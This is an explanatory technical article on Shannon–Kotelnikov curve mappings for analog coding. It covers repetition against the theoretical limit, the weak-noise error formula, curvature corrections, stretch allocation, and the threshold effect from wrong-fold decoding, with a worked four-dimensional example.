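# Shannon–Kotelnikov curve mappings and the threshold effect in analog coding

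## The problem: sending one number through several noisy channels

A Shannon–Kotelnikov mapping sends a continuous quantity, such as a temperature or a voltage, over a noisy channel without first turning it into bits. For each value of the quantity, the transmitter sends several numbers, which are the coordinates of a point on a curve. As the quantity varies, the point moves along the curve. Noise pushes the point off the curve, and the receiver estimates the point's original position on the curve.

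Much of the design consists of choosing how long to make the curve. A longer curve spreads the values of the quantity further apart, so a given amount of noise causes a smaller error. But limited transmitter power confines the curve to a bounded region, where a long curve fits only by folding back past itself. Once the noise is comparable with the gap between neighbouring folds, the receiver sometimes picks the wrong fold and returns a value far from the true one. Engineers call this sudden loss of accuracy the threshold effect.

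Shannon–Kotelnikov mappings are a form of joint source-channel coding, which designs compression and error protection as one step. *Tight Lower Bounds on The Single-Error Detection Threshold for Analog Error-Correcting Codes* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the similar name "analog error-correcting code" for a different subject, linear codes that detect faults in analog computing hardware.

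### The channel and the score

Call the quantity x, the source. It is a single real number that varies at random from one transmission to the next, with mean zero and variance σₓ². The transmitter uses the channel N times for each x, and N is the channel dimension. The N uses can be successive moments on one radio link or simultaneous readings on N separate wires; the mathematics is the same. The transmitter turns x into the point

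S(x) = (S₁(x), S₂(x), …, S_N(x)),

and the channel adds an independent Gaussian error, with standard deviation σ, to each coordinate.

*Shannon-Kotel'nikov Mappings for Analog Point-to-Point Communications* (Floor and Ramstad, 2009) gives the rest of the standard setup in modern notation. The average square of the transmitted numbers can be at most P, the power limit. Without this limit, the sender could make the noise negligible by multiplying every signal by a large enough number. Performance is measured by the mean squared error D, the average of (x − x̂)², where x̂ is the receiver's estimate of x.

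Because errors are squared, rare large errors can greatly increase D. An error a hundred times the usual size adds ten thousand times as much to D, so one such error in every ten thousand transmissions is enough to double it.

Two ratios describe a system's performance:

- The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = P/σ², measures the quality of the channel.
- The signal-to-distortion ratio, SDR = σₓ²/D, measures the quality of the result.

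Engineers quote both in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm, so an SNR of 100 is 20 dB.

When N is above 1, the system uses bandwidth expansion. The name comes from the sampling theorem. A signal with no frequencies above W hertz is fully determined by 2W samples a second, so sending three channel numbers for every sample takes three times the bandwidth. The extra bandwidth should improve accuracy, but how much depends heavily on how the transmitter uses it.

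### Repetition and the theoretical limit

The simplest plan is to send the same number N times, scaled to use the available power. The receiver averages the N readings. The signal survives the averaging unchanged while the noise variance falls from σ² to σ²/N, so the average has an effective signal-to-noise ratio of N·SNR. If the source is Gaussian, values near zero are more probable than extreme ones, and the best estimate shrinks the average slightly towards zero. The remaining error is D = σₓ²/(1 + N·SNR), which gives

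SDR = 1 + N·SNR.

Khina, Pettersson and colleagues (2016) give 2·SNR for N = 2 in *Multi-Rate Control over AWGN Channels via Analog Joint Source-Channel Coding*. The 1 is missing because they use a different convention, an unbiased estimate without the shrinking.

On a 20 dB channel, repetition with N = 3 reaches an SDR of 301, or 24.8 dB. A single use gives an SDR of 101, or 20.0 dB, so the two extra uses add less than 5 dB.

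Khina and colleagues explain geometrically why repetition gains so little. Repetition places the source on the diagonal line through the channel space where all coordinates are equal. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate is the same in every direction, so rotating the diagonal onto one of the axes changes nothing. Repeating x over three uses is therefore equivalent to putting all the power into one use and sending nothing in the other two, so the gain comes entirely from the extra power.

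Information theory puts the ceiling far higher. Describing a Gaussian source to within a mean squared error D takes at least ½ log₂(σₓ²/D) bits, a quantity known as the rate-distortion function. One use of the channel carries at most ½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits, its capacity. Kleiner and Rimoldi (2009), in *Asymptotically Optimal Joint Source-Channel Coding with Minimal Delay*, derive the limit in a line by requiring that the bits needed not exceed the bits that N uses can carry:

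SDR ≤ (1 + SNR)^N.

The right-hand side is the optimal performance theoretically attainable (OPTA). *Communication in the Presence of Noise* (Shannon, 1949) ends with an equivalent formula, written in terms of the source and channel bandwidths.

On the 20 dB channel, each use carries at most 3.33 bits, so three uses carry just under 10. OPTA is 101³, a little over a million, or 60.1 dB. The typical error with repetition is about 5.8% of the source's standard deviation, compared with about 0.1% for a system at the limit.

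The gap is specific to bandwidth expansion on a good channel. With N = 1 the two formulas are identical, so sending a Gaussian number uncoded is optimal. On a very poor channel they give nearly the same value for any N: at −10 dB and N = 3, repetition gives 1.30 and OPTA 1.33. They separate quickly as the channel improves, because each extra 10 dB of SNR adds about 10 dB to the SDR of repetition but about 10·N dB to OPTA.

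OPTA is a bound for systems with unlimited delay and complexity, which may encode thousands of source numbers together. A system that encodes one number at a time stays strictly below it whenever N is above 1, a result that Kleiner and Rimoldi credit to Ingber and colleagues in 2008. *Few-Shot Channel-Agnostic Analog Coding* (2024) lists the best achievable SDR for a single source number sent over N uses as unknown. Kleiner and Rimoldi construct a one-number-at-a-time code that achieves the exponent N, with an SDR that grows as SNR^N divided by (log SNR)^(N−1). Because of the divisor, the code's gap to OPTA in decibels grows without limit, but slowly, and much more slowly than the gap for repetition.

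### What a digital system does instead

Almost all present-day communication systems digitise x instead. A quantiser rounds x to the nearest entry in a finite list and writes the entry's index as bits. An error-correcting code then adds redundancy so that the receiver can correct bits the noise has flipped. Gündüz, Wigger and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Source-Channel Coding*, attribute the dominance of this design to its modularity and to Shannon's separation theorem. The theorem shows that, in the limit of infinitely long blocks, engineers can design the compression and the error correction independently and still approach the best possible performance. For short blocks, the best joint design performs better than the best separate one.

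Digital systems also have two well-known traits when the channel differs from the one they were designed for, as Wang, Alajaji and Linder describe in *Hybrid Digital-Analog Coding of Memoryless Gaussian Sources over AWGN Channels*. Below the design SNR, performance degrades drastically because the error-correcting code fails and the quantiser's output is sensitive to wrong bits. Above the design SNR, performance stays constant, which they call the levelling-off effect, because the rounding error was fixed at the transmitter and a better channel cannot reduce it.

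An idealised calculation gives the size of both. Suppose an engineer designs a system for a channel SNR of 15 dB, with three channel uses per source number. The channel then carries at most 7.54 bits per source number, and a perfect digital system with unlimited block length achieves an SDR of 45.4 dB. The table shows how the same system performs on other channels.

| Actual SNR | Repetition | Ideal digital system built for 15 dB | OPTA |
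|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 14.9 dB | decoding fails | 31.2 dB |
| 15 dB | 19.8 dB | 45.4 dB | 45.4 dB |
| 20 dB | 24.8 dB | 45.4 dB | 60.1 dB |
| 25 dB | 29.8 dB | 45.4 dB | 75.0 dB |

Real codes fail over a range of SNRs rather than at a single point, though Shannon noted that the threshold becomes very sharp as a system approaches the ideal. *Unlocking High-Fidelity Analog Joint Source-Channel Coding on Standard Digital Transceivers* (2026) gives an example with images. A learned transmission system that had to pass through standard WiFi's error-correcting code produced only blurry blobs below 15 dB. The paper's alternative makes the same digital hardware imitate an analog transmitter. It lost quality gradually as the channel worsened, but gave up a little quality on good channels.

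Repetition has neither fault. Its performance improves and degrades gradually with the channel, but in the 20 dB example it is 35 dB below the limit. Curve mappings are designed to keep some of this gradual behaviour while using the extra dimensions more effectively.

### Kotelnikov's two kinds of noise

Vladimir Kotelnikov was a Soviet radio engineer who worked on encrypted telephone links during the war. In his doctoral thesis, *The Theory of Optimum Noise Immunity*, Kotelnikov (1947) asked how far better receivers and signal shapes could reduce the effect of noise at a fixed transmitter power. The preface dates the thesis's presentation to January 1947, but Nikitov and Nazarov (2025), in *Academician V.A. Kotelnikov's works (1932–1946)*, date the defence to 1946. The thesis was not published as a book until 1956.

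In his thesis, Kotelnikov divided messages into three kinds: discrete symbols, as in telegraphy; whole waveforms, as in telephony; and separate numbers that can take any value in a range. His example of the third kind was telemetry, in which an instrument reports temperatures or pressures at intervals. Curve mappings developed from the part of the thesis about this third kind.

He judged each signal by how well it would do with an ideal receiver, the one that corrupts the message least. No real receiver can do better, so an engineer can reject a signal that performs badly under ideal reception without building anything. The engineer can also see how much an existing receiver could still be improved.

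For separate numbers, Kotelnikov treated weak noise and strong noise in different chapters, and later work on curve mappings also treats them separately. As Floor and Ramstad explain, the error under weak noise varies gradually with the size of the noise, and an engineer can calculate it from how the signal changes near the true value, ignoring the rest of the curve. Strong noise also causes large errors, called anomalous errors, when the receiver picks a point on a distant part of the curve. An exact formula for the total error is usually very hard to find, if one exists at all, so handling the two contributions separately makes the calculation practical.

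The thesis's examples fit this division. Amplitude modulation, which moves the signal along a straight line, appears only in the chapters on weak noise. A straight line never curves back near the true point. Pulse-time modulation, which encodes a number in the timing of a pulse, and frequency modulation both trace curves through signal space, and Kotelnikov considered both again under strong noise. He did the same with a system he devised to raise noise immunity without using more energy, time or bandwidth.

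### Shannon's line through a square

Shannon's 1949 paper reaches the same trade-off geometrically. It treats a message as a point in one space, a signal as a point in another, and modulation as a map from the first space to the second. Noise creates a small region of uncertainty around each signal point. The receiver maps signals back to messages.

Shannon then compared ways of mapping a line into a larger space. The least useful sends each x to the point (x, x) on the diagonal of a square. This is repetition with N = 2, and it wastes the added dimension. A better map, which Shannon likened to frequency modulation, follows a curve through the space. In three dimensions, the curve starts on one axis at unit distance from the origin, follows a quarter circle to the second axis, then follows another to the third. Each added dimension lengthens the curve, but it stays on the surface of a sphere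 and leaves the interior empty.

An efficient curve winds back and forth until it fills the space. Ten parallel passes across a unit square make a line about ten units long, with neighbouring passes a tenth of a unit apart. Twenty passes double the length and halve the gap. At a spacing of a tenth, a unit cube holds about a hundred passes, which make a line about a hundred units long. Each extra dimension multiplies the length available at a given spacing, which is the geometric counterpart of the exponent N in OPTA.

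While the noise is small compared with the gap between passes of the line, a longer line gives better accuracy because the effect of the noise is smaller relative to the line's length. At a critical noise level, the receiver can no longer tell which pass the signal came from. Shannon concluded that any system that tries to make full use of a wider band will have a threshold effect. He noted that engineers already knew this effect from pulse-code modulation, the standard method of sending sampled sound as digital pulses.

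Shannon traced the threshold to topology. No continuous one-to-one map exists between regions of different dimension, so any one-to-one map between them must jump somewhere. This argument is not strict, because a receiver's map need not be one-to-one, and a receiver that averages over all plausible source values can vary continuously with the received signal. But its output must still change by a large amount over the short distance between neighbouring passes of the curve, and noise large enough to cross that distance does as much damage as it would with a jump.

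Shannon's picture makes it plausible that every densely wound curve has a critical noise level, but he gives no formula for that level or for the error above and below it. Kotelnikov's thesis addresses those calculations. Nikitov and Nazarov present Shannon's work as largely a rediscovery of Kotelnikov's. For curves specifically, Shannon's picture of the wound line and Kotelnikov's separate treatment of weak and strong noise serve different purposes, and modern analyses such as Floor and Ramstad's use both.

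A designer has to choose a curve, a stretch and a decoder. The curve's shape determines how close together the points for distant source values lie. The stretch, written ‖S′(x)‖, is the distance moved along the curve per unit change in x. It determines the size of small errors and can vary along the curve. The decoder turns a received point back into a source value. The most common decoder picks the nearest point on the curve, which under Gaussian noise is the point most likely to have produced the reading. These choices depend on one another, because a stretch that suits one shape and noise level may push another shape past its threshold.

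Language models represent some numbers on curves of this sort. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in the current line of text on a curve that ripples through a few dimensions of the model's internal state. Using fewer dimensions for such a curve makes nearby values harder to tell apart, so the theory of curve mappings applies to a model's counts as well as to radio signals.

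## Setting the resolution: how stretching the curve reduces small errors

Under weak noise, the typical size of the error increases with the noise level and decreases with the stretch ‖S′(x)‖ at the point sent. Kotelnikov derived the size of this error by two methods before interpreting it geometrically. Floor and Ramstad start from the geometry, which makes the result easier to see.

### The weak-noise error

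Suppose the transmitter sends the value x₀. The receiver reads y = S(x₀) + n, where n is the vector of N independent Gaussian errors, and picks the nearest point on the curve. Close to S(x₀) the curve is almost straight, so its tangent can stand in for it:

S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + S′(x₀)(x − x₀).

The error then follows in four steps.

1. The nearest point on a straight line is the foot of the perpendicular from y. The gap between y and the chosen point is therefore at right angles to the tangent: S′(x₀) · [n − S′(x₀)(x̂ − x₀)] = 0.
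2. Solving for the error gives x̂ − x₀ = S′(x₀) · n / ‖S′(x₀)‖².
3. Split the noise into a part n∥ along the tangent and a part n⊥ across it. The dot product with S′(x₀) removes n⊥ and leaves ‖S′(x₀)‖ n∥, so the error is n∥ / ‖S′(x₀)‖.
4. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so n∥ has standard deviation σ whichever way the tangent points.

The mean squared error at x₀ is therefore

E[(x̂ − x₀)²] ≈ σ² / ‖S′(x₀)‖².

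The stretch works like the scale of a map. A one-millimetre slip is an error of 100 metres on a 1:100,000 map and 10 metres on a 1:10,000 map. Similarly, doubling the stretch halves the typical error and divides the squared error by four.

The channel dimension N does not appear in the formula. With four channel uses, the noise has four components, but the three perpendicular to the curve do not contribute to small errors. Extra dimensions help by making room for a longer curve.

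To get the error for the whole source, average over its values. If p(x) is the source's probability density, the weak-noise error is

D ≈ σ² ∫ p(x) / ‖S′(x)‖² dx.

*Curves on Flat Tori and Analog Source-Channel Codes* (Campello, Torezzan and Costa, 2013) uses this formula for the "low-noise regime", in which the chance of a large noise vector is negligible.

### Why bending alone gains nothing

The length of a curve is the integral of its stretch, L = ∫ ‖S′(x)‖ dx, as Floor and Ramstad (2021), in *Tools for Analysis of Shannon-Kotel'nikov Mappings*, set out. If x runs over a range of length 1 and the point moves at constant speed, the speed equals L. For a uniform source the error is then

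D ≈ σ² / L².

Small errors don't depend on how the curve bends, so a straight wire and a coiled wire of the same length give the same ones. If the source values are marked along the wire like the marks on a ruler, bending the wire doesn't change their spacing. Noise that moves the estimate a given distance along the wire therefore changes the estimated value by the same amount, whether the wire is straight or coiled.

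Cutting the wire makes no difference either, except for values very close to the cuts. Campello and colleagues use this by spreading one source over several separate curves. Small errors then depend on the total length of the curves.

Designers bend curves only to fit more length within the power limit. Floor and Ramstad point out that the weak-noise formula alone would justify stretching the curve without end. The risk of picking the wrong fold prevents this.

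### A worked example with two rotating hands

A simple curve in four dimensions shows the gain. Let x be uniform on a circle of length 1, so that 0 and 1 are the same value and an error is the shorter way round. The transmitter sends

S(x) = (cos 2πx, sin 2πx, cos 2πax, sin 2πax) / √2,

where a is a whole number.

The first two coordinates act like a clock hand that turns once as x goes from 0 to 1. The last two act like another hand that turns a times over the same range. The slow hand gives a coarse reading of x, and the fast hand refines it. Each hand has length 1/√2, so every point of the curve is at distance 1 from the origin and the total power over the four channel uses is 1 for any a.

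Differentiating each coordinate gives the speed:

S′(x) = (−2π sin 2πx, 2π cos 2πx, −2πa sin 2πax, 2πa cos 2πax) / √2.

In the squared length, each sine pairs with its cosine and the dependence on x cancels:

‖S′(x)‖² = ½ [(2π)² + (2πa)²] = 2π²(1 + a²).

With a = 1, the two hands move together and the curve is a circle of radius 1, with squared speed 4π² ≈ 39.5. Raising a to 8 increases the squared speed to 2π² × 65 ≈ 1,283, which reduces the mean square of small errors by a factor of 32.5 at the same power.

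The speed is the same everywhere because the curve belongs to a larger class of curves with constant stretch. *Constant Curvature Curve Tube Codes for Low-Latency Analog Error Correction* (Buvarp, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) studies this class, whose curves can be built from any number of such hands. The paper's length formula gives 35.8 for a = 8, which agrees with the square root of 1,283.

With σ = 0.05 and a power of ¼ per channel use, the SNR is 0.25/0.0025 = 100, or 20 dB, the same as in the earlier repetition example. The table also includes a straight line with the same average power, which is repetition over four uses. For this line, x runs over an interval of length 1.

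| Curve | Length | Mean squared error | Typical error | SDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.46 | 2.1×10⁻⁴ | 0.0144 | 26.0 dB |
| Circle, a = 1 | 6.28 | 6.3×10⁻⁵ | 0.0080 | 31.2 dB |
| a = 8 | 35.8 | 1.9×10⁻⁶ | 0.0014 | 46.3 dB |

These figures cover only small errors. The SDR column uses a source variance of 1/12, the variance of a number uniformly distributed on a range of length 1.

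The power need not be split equally between the hands. If the slow hand has length r₁ and the fast hand r₂, with r₁² + r₂² = 1, the squared speed is 4π²(r₁² + a²r₂²), so moving power to the fast hand lengthens the curve. *Low-Latency Joint Source-Channel Coding with Multiple Constant Curvature Curves* (2026) compares lengths over a range of power splits at fixed total power. For a = 8, giving the fast hand all the power would nearly double the squared speed, to about 2,527. But without the slow hand, the curve would become a circle traced eight times, and eight different source values would share every point.

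A closed curve suits a source on a circle, but it maps the lowest and highest values of a source on an interval to the same point. Campello and colleagues avoid this by using only part of the curve, and found in their simulations that 70% to 80% of it was enough. Under the weak-noise formula, shortening the curve this way raises the mean squared error by a factor of 1/0.8² ≈ 1.6 to 1/0.7² ≈ 2.0.

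### The correction for curvature

The tangent approximation ignores any bending of the curve within the range of the noise. The curvature κ measures how sharply a curve bends. The osculating circle, which is the circle that best fits the curve near a point, has radius 1/κ. For a curve with constant speed, κ = ‖S″‖ / ‖S′‖².

Floor and Ramstad replace the tangent with the osculating circle and obtain a second-order estimate:

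E[(x̂ − x₀)²] ≈ (σ² / ‖S′(x₀)‖²) (1 + σ²κ²/4).

Their derivation treats the noise along the curve as a chord of the circle joining the sent point to the decoded one. It leaves out the noise across the curve, which also affects the decoded point when the curve bends. Noise that pushes the received point towards the centre of the circle makes a given tangential displacement cover a larger angle. Noise that pushes it outwards makes the angle smaller, but by less.

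Including both parts of the noise changes the size of the correction. On a circle of radius ρ = 1/κ, the nearest-point decoder has an angular error of arctan[n∥ / (ρ + n⊥)], where n⊥ is the noise pointing directly away from the centre. Squaring this error, expanding it for small noise and averaging over both parts gives the factor 1 + σ²κ². The published factor has the right form, but its correction is a quarter of the correct size for this decoder.

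In the worked example, suppose a = 8, the transmitter sends x = 0, and the noise is (0.03, 0.04, −0.06, 0.05). The tangent formula predicts an error of 0.00152. The nearest point on the curve is at x = 0.00166, so the error is about 9% larger than predicted, mainly because the third noise component pushes the fast hand inwards. Over many readings, the inward and outward pushes nearly cancel, so the average correction is much smaller.

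For this curve,

κ = √2 · √(1 + a⁴) / (1 + a²),

which is 1 for the plain circle and 1.39 for a = 8. At σ = 0.05 and a = 8, Floor and Ramstad's factor adds 0.12% to the mean squared error and the fuller one adds 0.48%. Either is negligible beside the 32.5-fold gain from length. Raising a further hardly changes this, since κ never exceeds √2. Curvature therefore puts no useful limit on a.

A designer can generally ignore the correction when the noise is small compared with the radius of the osculating circle. If σ is a tenth of the radius, the fuller factor adds 1%. If σ is a third of the radius, it adds 11%, and the approximation itself is becoming rough. Straight segments have no curvature, so they need no correction. Floor and Ramstad also note that mappings found by numerical search bend less as the SNR falls.

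### Constant and variable stretch

So far the point has moved along the curve at constant speed. A designer can instead change which source values occupy which parts of the curve. Buvarp and colleagues describe the encoder as a stretching function, which assigns each source value a position along the curve, followed by a folding function, which turns that position into a point in the channel space. Changing only the stretching function leaves the curve's shape and total length unchanged.

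For a uniform source, constant speed gives the lowest mean squared error. Suppose instead that the speed is 1.5L for half the source values and 0.5L for the other half, so that the total length is still L. Compared with constant speed, the mean squared error is 0.44 times as large for the first half and 4 times as large for the second, so the average is 2.2 times as large. Because the error varies as the inverse square of the speed, slowing down raises it more than speeding up by the same amount lowers it.

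Campello and colleagues prove a version of this for a source spread over several curves. When the noise is weak, it is best to give each curve a share of the source range proportional to its length. The stretch is then the same everywhere, and the error is σ²/L², where L is the total length of the curves.

When some values are more probable than others, it pays to give them more of the curve. The problem is to choose the speed v(x) that minimises ∫ p(x)/v(x)² dx while keeping ∫ v(x) dx equal to L. Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for the fixed length and setting the derivative with respect to v(x) to zero gives 2p(x)/v(x)³ = λ, so

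v(x) ∝ p(x)^(1/3).

Campello and colleagues use this cube-root rule to adapt their curves to Gaussian sources. They first pass x through a companding function, which spreads out the common values and squeezes the rare ones. The receiver decodes the position on the curve and then applies the inverse function. With the best speed, the error becomes

D ≈ (σ²/L²) (∫ p(x)^(1/3) dx)³.

Suppose x falls in one half of its range 90% of the time and in the other half 10%, and is uniform within each half. The common half is nine times as probable, so the curve's speed there should be the cube root of nine, or about 2.08, times its speed in the rare half.

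| Rule for the speed | Error, common half | Error, rare half | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cube root of the probability | 0.55 | 2.37 | 0.73 |
| Proportional to the probability | 0.31 | 25.0 | 2.78 |

The errors are mean squares, relative to constant speed. The cube-root rule reduces the average error by 27% but more than doubles the error for rare values. Making the speed proportional to the probability spreads transmissions evenly along the curve, but it gives rare values so little of the curve's length that the average error is higher than with constant speed.

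For a Gaussian source, the best speed follows a Gaussian shape √3 times as wide as the source's distribution. Three standard deviations from the mean, the speed is 22% of its value at the mean, and the mean squared error is 20 times its value there. At the same curve length, a Gaussian source has an SDR about 4.3 dB lower than a uniform source, because the curve has to cover a wide range of values that seldom occur.

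The same method works when some values matter more for reasons other than probability. If squared error at x has weight w(x), the designer replaces p(x) with w(x)p(x) in the rule. Where the weight is eight times as large, the best stretch is twice as large. For example, a controller that must hold a temperature near a critical point might use most of the curve for readings near that point, with coarser resolution elsewhere.

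The cube-root rule assumes that all parts of the curve use the same power, as they do when every point is the same distance from the origin. On a spiral, the outer parts use more, so the choice of stretch also affects the power used. The rule also assumes that the noise is weak at every source value and that the speed changes little over the distance the noise moves a point. Where the speed is close to zero, the formula gives an error approaching infinity, although the real error cannot exceed the source's range.

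### Fisher information and the Cramér–Rao bound

Statisticians describe the same local precision with Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of a reading changes as x changes. For Gaussian noise, the logarithm of that probability is −‖y − S(x)‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The variance of its derivative with respect to x is the Fisher information, ‖S′(x)‖²/σ². By the Cramér–Rao bound, the mean squared error of any unbiased estimator is at least the inverse, σ²/‖S′(x)‖², which equals the weak-noise error. So while the noise is weak, no unbiased decoder can do noticeably better than picking the nearest point. In the worked example at σ = 0.05, the Fisher information is about 15,800 for the plain circle and 513,000 for a = 8. Both figures depend only on the speed at the point sent, so they would be the same if another fold of the curve passed close by.

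## Finding the threshold: when noise carries the signal to another fold

The weak-noise formula holds only above a critical SNR. Below it, anomalous errors make up most of the mean squared error. *Trade-offs Between Weak-Noise Performance and Probability of Anomaly in Parameter Estimation* (2023) describes this change as a sudden transition between two modes of behaviour. To find the critical SNR, a designer needs to know how close the folds are in the channel space and how much their source values differ.

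### Why a long curve passes close to itself

In *Threshold Effects in Parameter Estimation as Phase Transitions in Statistical Mechanics*, Merhav (2010) considers signals of equal energy, whose points lie on a sphere. A long curve on that sphere must bend sharply and often, so some source values that are far apart map to points that are close together.

The curve with two rotating hands and a = 8 shows how this happens. Every point is at distance 1 from the origin, so no two points are more than 2 apart, yet the curve is 35.8 long. As x goes from 0 to 1/8, the fast hand makes one full turn while the slow hand turns only 45°. The points for 0 and 1/8 therefore differ only in the slow hand. They are 0.54 apart in a straight line but 4.5 apart along the curve.

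The possible positions of the two hands form a torus, the surface of a ring, with area 2π² ≈ 19.7. The curve winds round this surface with even spacing, so its length times the gap between neighbouring folds equals the area. Campello and colleagues derive an equivalent formula. For a = 8 the curve's length is 35.8, so the gap measured along the surface is 19.7/35.8 ≈ 0.55.

### Plotting the self-distance

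The self-distance d(δ) is the straight-line distance between the points for two source values that differ by δ:

d(δ) = ‖S(x + δ) − S(x)‖.

When a hand of length r turns through an angle θ, its tip moves a squared distance of 2r²(1 − cos θ). Each hand in the example has r² = ½, so it contributes 1 − cos θ. The slow hand turns through 2πδ and the fast hand through 16πδ, which gives

d(δ)² = 2 − cos 2πδ − cos 16πδ.

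The starting value x has cancelled, so one graph describes the whole curve. We can draw it by computing d(δ) from δ = 0 to δ = ½, with at least twenty steps for each turn of the fast hand. The other half of the graph is a mirror image.

The graph starts at zero with a slope of 35.8, which is the stretch. It rises to about 1.44 near δ = 1/16, where the fast hand points the opposite way, then falls as the fast hand returns to its original direction. Each later dip marks a fold.

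| Difference δ at the dip | Self-distance | Chance of preferring that point at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.123 | 0.538 | 3.6×10⁻³ |
| 0.248 | 0.996 | 3.2×10⁻⁷ |
| 0.373 | 1.305 | 3.4×10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.500 | 1.414 | 7.7×10⁻¹³ |

The height of a dip shows how much noise it takes to reach the fold, and its position shows the size of the resulting error. The first dip falls slightly before 1/8 because turning both hands back a little from that point brings the slow hand closer to its starting position while barely moving the fast hand away from its own.

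Most curves are less regular, and their self-distance depends on x as well as δ. A designer can then plot the distance against both x and δ, or plot the smallest distance over all x for each δ. The low values near δ = 0 come from neighbouring points on the same stretch of curve, so only dips after the first rise count as folds.

### The chance of choosing the wrong fold

Suppose the transmitter sends point A, and another fold passes through point B at distance d from A. Three steps give the chance that a nearest-point decoder chooses B over A.

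1. The decoder prefers B when the received point lies beyond the plane halfway between A and B.
2. Only the noise along the line from A to B moves the received point towards that plane. This component is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, whatever the direction of the line.
3. The received point crosses the plane when this component exceeds d/2.

The chance is therefore

P = Q(d/2σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds z. The function falls very quickly: Q(1) is 0.16, Q(3) is 0.0013 and Q(5) is about 3 in ten million.

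If B's source value differs from the true one by J, the fold adds the squared size of the jump times its probability, J²·Q(d/2σ), to the mean squared error. Floor and Ramstad define the anomalous error of a whole curve as the average of this product over all source values. Their definition includes only jumps to the nearest fold, and they limit it to noise close to the level for which the curve works best.

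In the example, every point has two nearest folds, one for a larger source value and one for a smaller. Counting both, and adding the weak-noise error, gives

D ≈ σ²/1,283 + 2 × 0.123² × Q(0.269/σ).

One example shows the difference between the two kinds of error. The transmitter sends x = 0, and the noise is (−0.12, 0.30, 0, −0.04), which mostly pushes the slow hand sideways. The point on the curve nearest the received signal is at x = 0.123. In the earlier example of a small error, a noise vector of length 0.093 caused an error of 0.00166. This noise vector is about three and a half times as long, but the error is 74 times as large.

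### Keeping a tube around the curve clear

A designer can also test a curve without calculating probabilities by checking whether a tube around it, with a radius r large enough to contain nearly all the noise, intersects itself. If it doesn't, noise that stays within the tube cannot move the received point closer to another fold than to the original one.

Floor and Ramstad describe the tube as a canal surface, the surface swept out by a sphere whose centre moves along the curve. They prove that it avoids meeting itself exactly when two conditions hold:

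- The smallest distance between folds is greater than 2r.
- The smallest radius of curvature is greater than r.

The first condition keeps the tubes around neighbouring folds apart, and the second keeps the tube from overlapping itself at a single bend. The tube is a stack of thin discs, each at right angles to the curve. On the inside of a bend, the discs tilt towards one another, and their planes meet at the centre of curvature. If r is greater than the radius of curvature, the discs overlap, even if no other fold is near.

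The reach of the curve is the largest radius that satisfies both conditions. *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (2017) proves that either a bottleneck or a region of high curvature determines the reach. A bottleneck is a pair of points joined by a line that meets the curve at right angles at both ends. *Lower bounds for the reach and applications* (2025) relates the reach to half the length of the shortest bottleneck and to the smallest radius of curvature.

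For a = 8, half the gap between folds is 0.269 and the radius of curvature is 0.72, so the gap limits the tube's radius. In four dimensions, the noise has three components perpendicular to the curve, and their combined length is below 4.59σ in 99.99% of transmissions. A tube of radius 4.59σ fits as long as σ is below 0.0585.

The tube test overestimates how often the decoder picks the wrong fold. At σ = 0.05, the noise across the curve exceeds the tube radius of 0.269 about 30 times as often as the decoder makes this error, because noise can leave the tube in any direction across the curve, and many of those directions have no other fold nearby. A designer who needs a guarantee can use the tube radius, but estimating the mean squared error requires the self-distance.

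### The threshold in the worked example

The table applies the formula for D to four noise levels. The last column is for the plain circle (a = 1) at the same power. The circle has no folds, so it has only the weak-noise error.

| σ | SNR | Chance of a wrong fold | Weak-noise error | Anomalous error | Total, a = 8 | Plain circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20.0 dB | 7.6×10⁻⁸ | 1.9×10⁻⁶ | 1.2×10⁻⁹ | 1.9×10⁻⁶ | 6.3×10⁻⁵ |
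| 0.075 | 16.5 dB | 3.4×10⁻⁴ | 4.4×10⁻⁶ | 5.1×10⁻⁶ | 9.5×10⁻⁶ | 1.4×10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1 | 14.0 dB | 0.0072 | 7.8×10⁻⁶ | 1.1×10⁻⁴ | 1.2×10⁻⁴ | 2.5×10⁻⁴ |
| 0.2 | 8.0 dB | 0.18 | 3.1×10⁻⁵ | 2.7×10⁻³ | 2.8×10⁻³ | 1.0×10⁻³ |

At σ = 0.05, anomalous errors are so rare that they add less than a thousandth to the total error. Small and anomalous errors contribute equally at σ = 0.074, the threshold of this curve. At that noise level, about one transmission in 3,600 lands on the wrong fold, but each such error contributes about 3,600 times as much as a typical small one. At σ = 0.1, anomalous errors contribute 14 times as much as small errors.

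The curve still has a lower total error than the circle when the noise is somewhat above the threshold. At σ = 0.1, its error is less than half the circle's. The circle becomes the better choice at about σ = 0.118, and at σ = 0.2 its error is a little over a third of the curve's. So the best value of a depends on the noise.

These totals use a nearest-fold approximation, which ignores jumps across two or more folds. At σ = 0.1 this makes no visible difference, because the next fold is almost twice as far away. At σ = 0.2 the approximation is less accurate, and adding a separate term for every fold raises the total from 0.0028 to 0.0037. The circle does better by either figure, though the higher one counts some errors more than once, because a single large noise vector can cross several halfway planes.

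### Why the change is abrupt

The anomalous error grows much faster with noise than the weak-noise error. The weak-noise error is proportional to σ², so doubling σ from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplies it by four. The anomalous error depends on the Gaussian tail, which varies roughly as exp(−d²/8σ²), so the same doubling multiplies the anomalous error by about 94,000. At the threshold, a 1% increase in σ raises the weak-noise error by 2% and the anomalous error by 14%.

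Doubling σ lowers the SNR by 6 dB. The circle's SDR also falls by 6 dB, from 31.2 to 25.2 dB, but the SDR for a = 8 falls by 18 dB, from 46.3 to 28.5 dB.

Steep as it is, this change is continuous. Merhav explains when a true break appears. For signals of fixed bandwidth, he gives the total error as roughly

D ≈ N₀/(2W²E) + B·K·exp(−E/2N₀),

where E is the signal's energy, N₀ is the noise power per unit of bandwidth, W is the bandwidth, K is the number of dimensions and B is a constant. The first term is the weak-noise error and the second is the anomalous error. Both vary smoothly with the noise, so there is no break.

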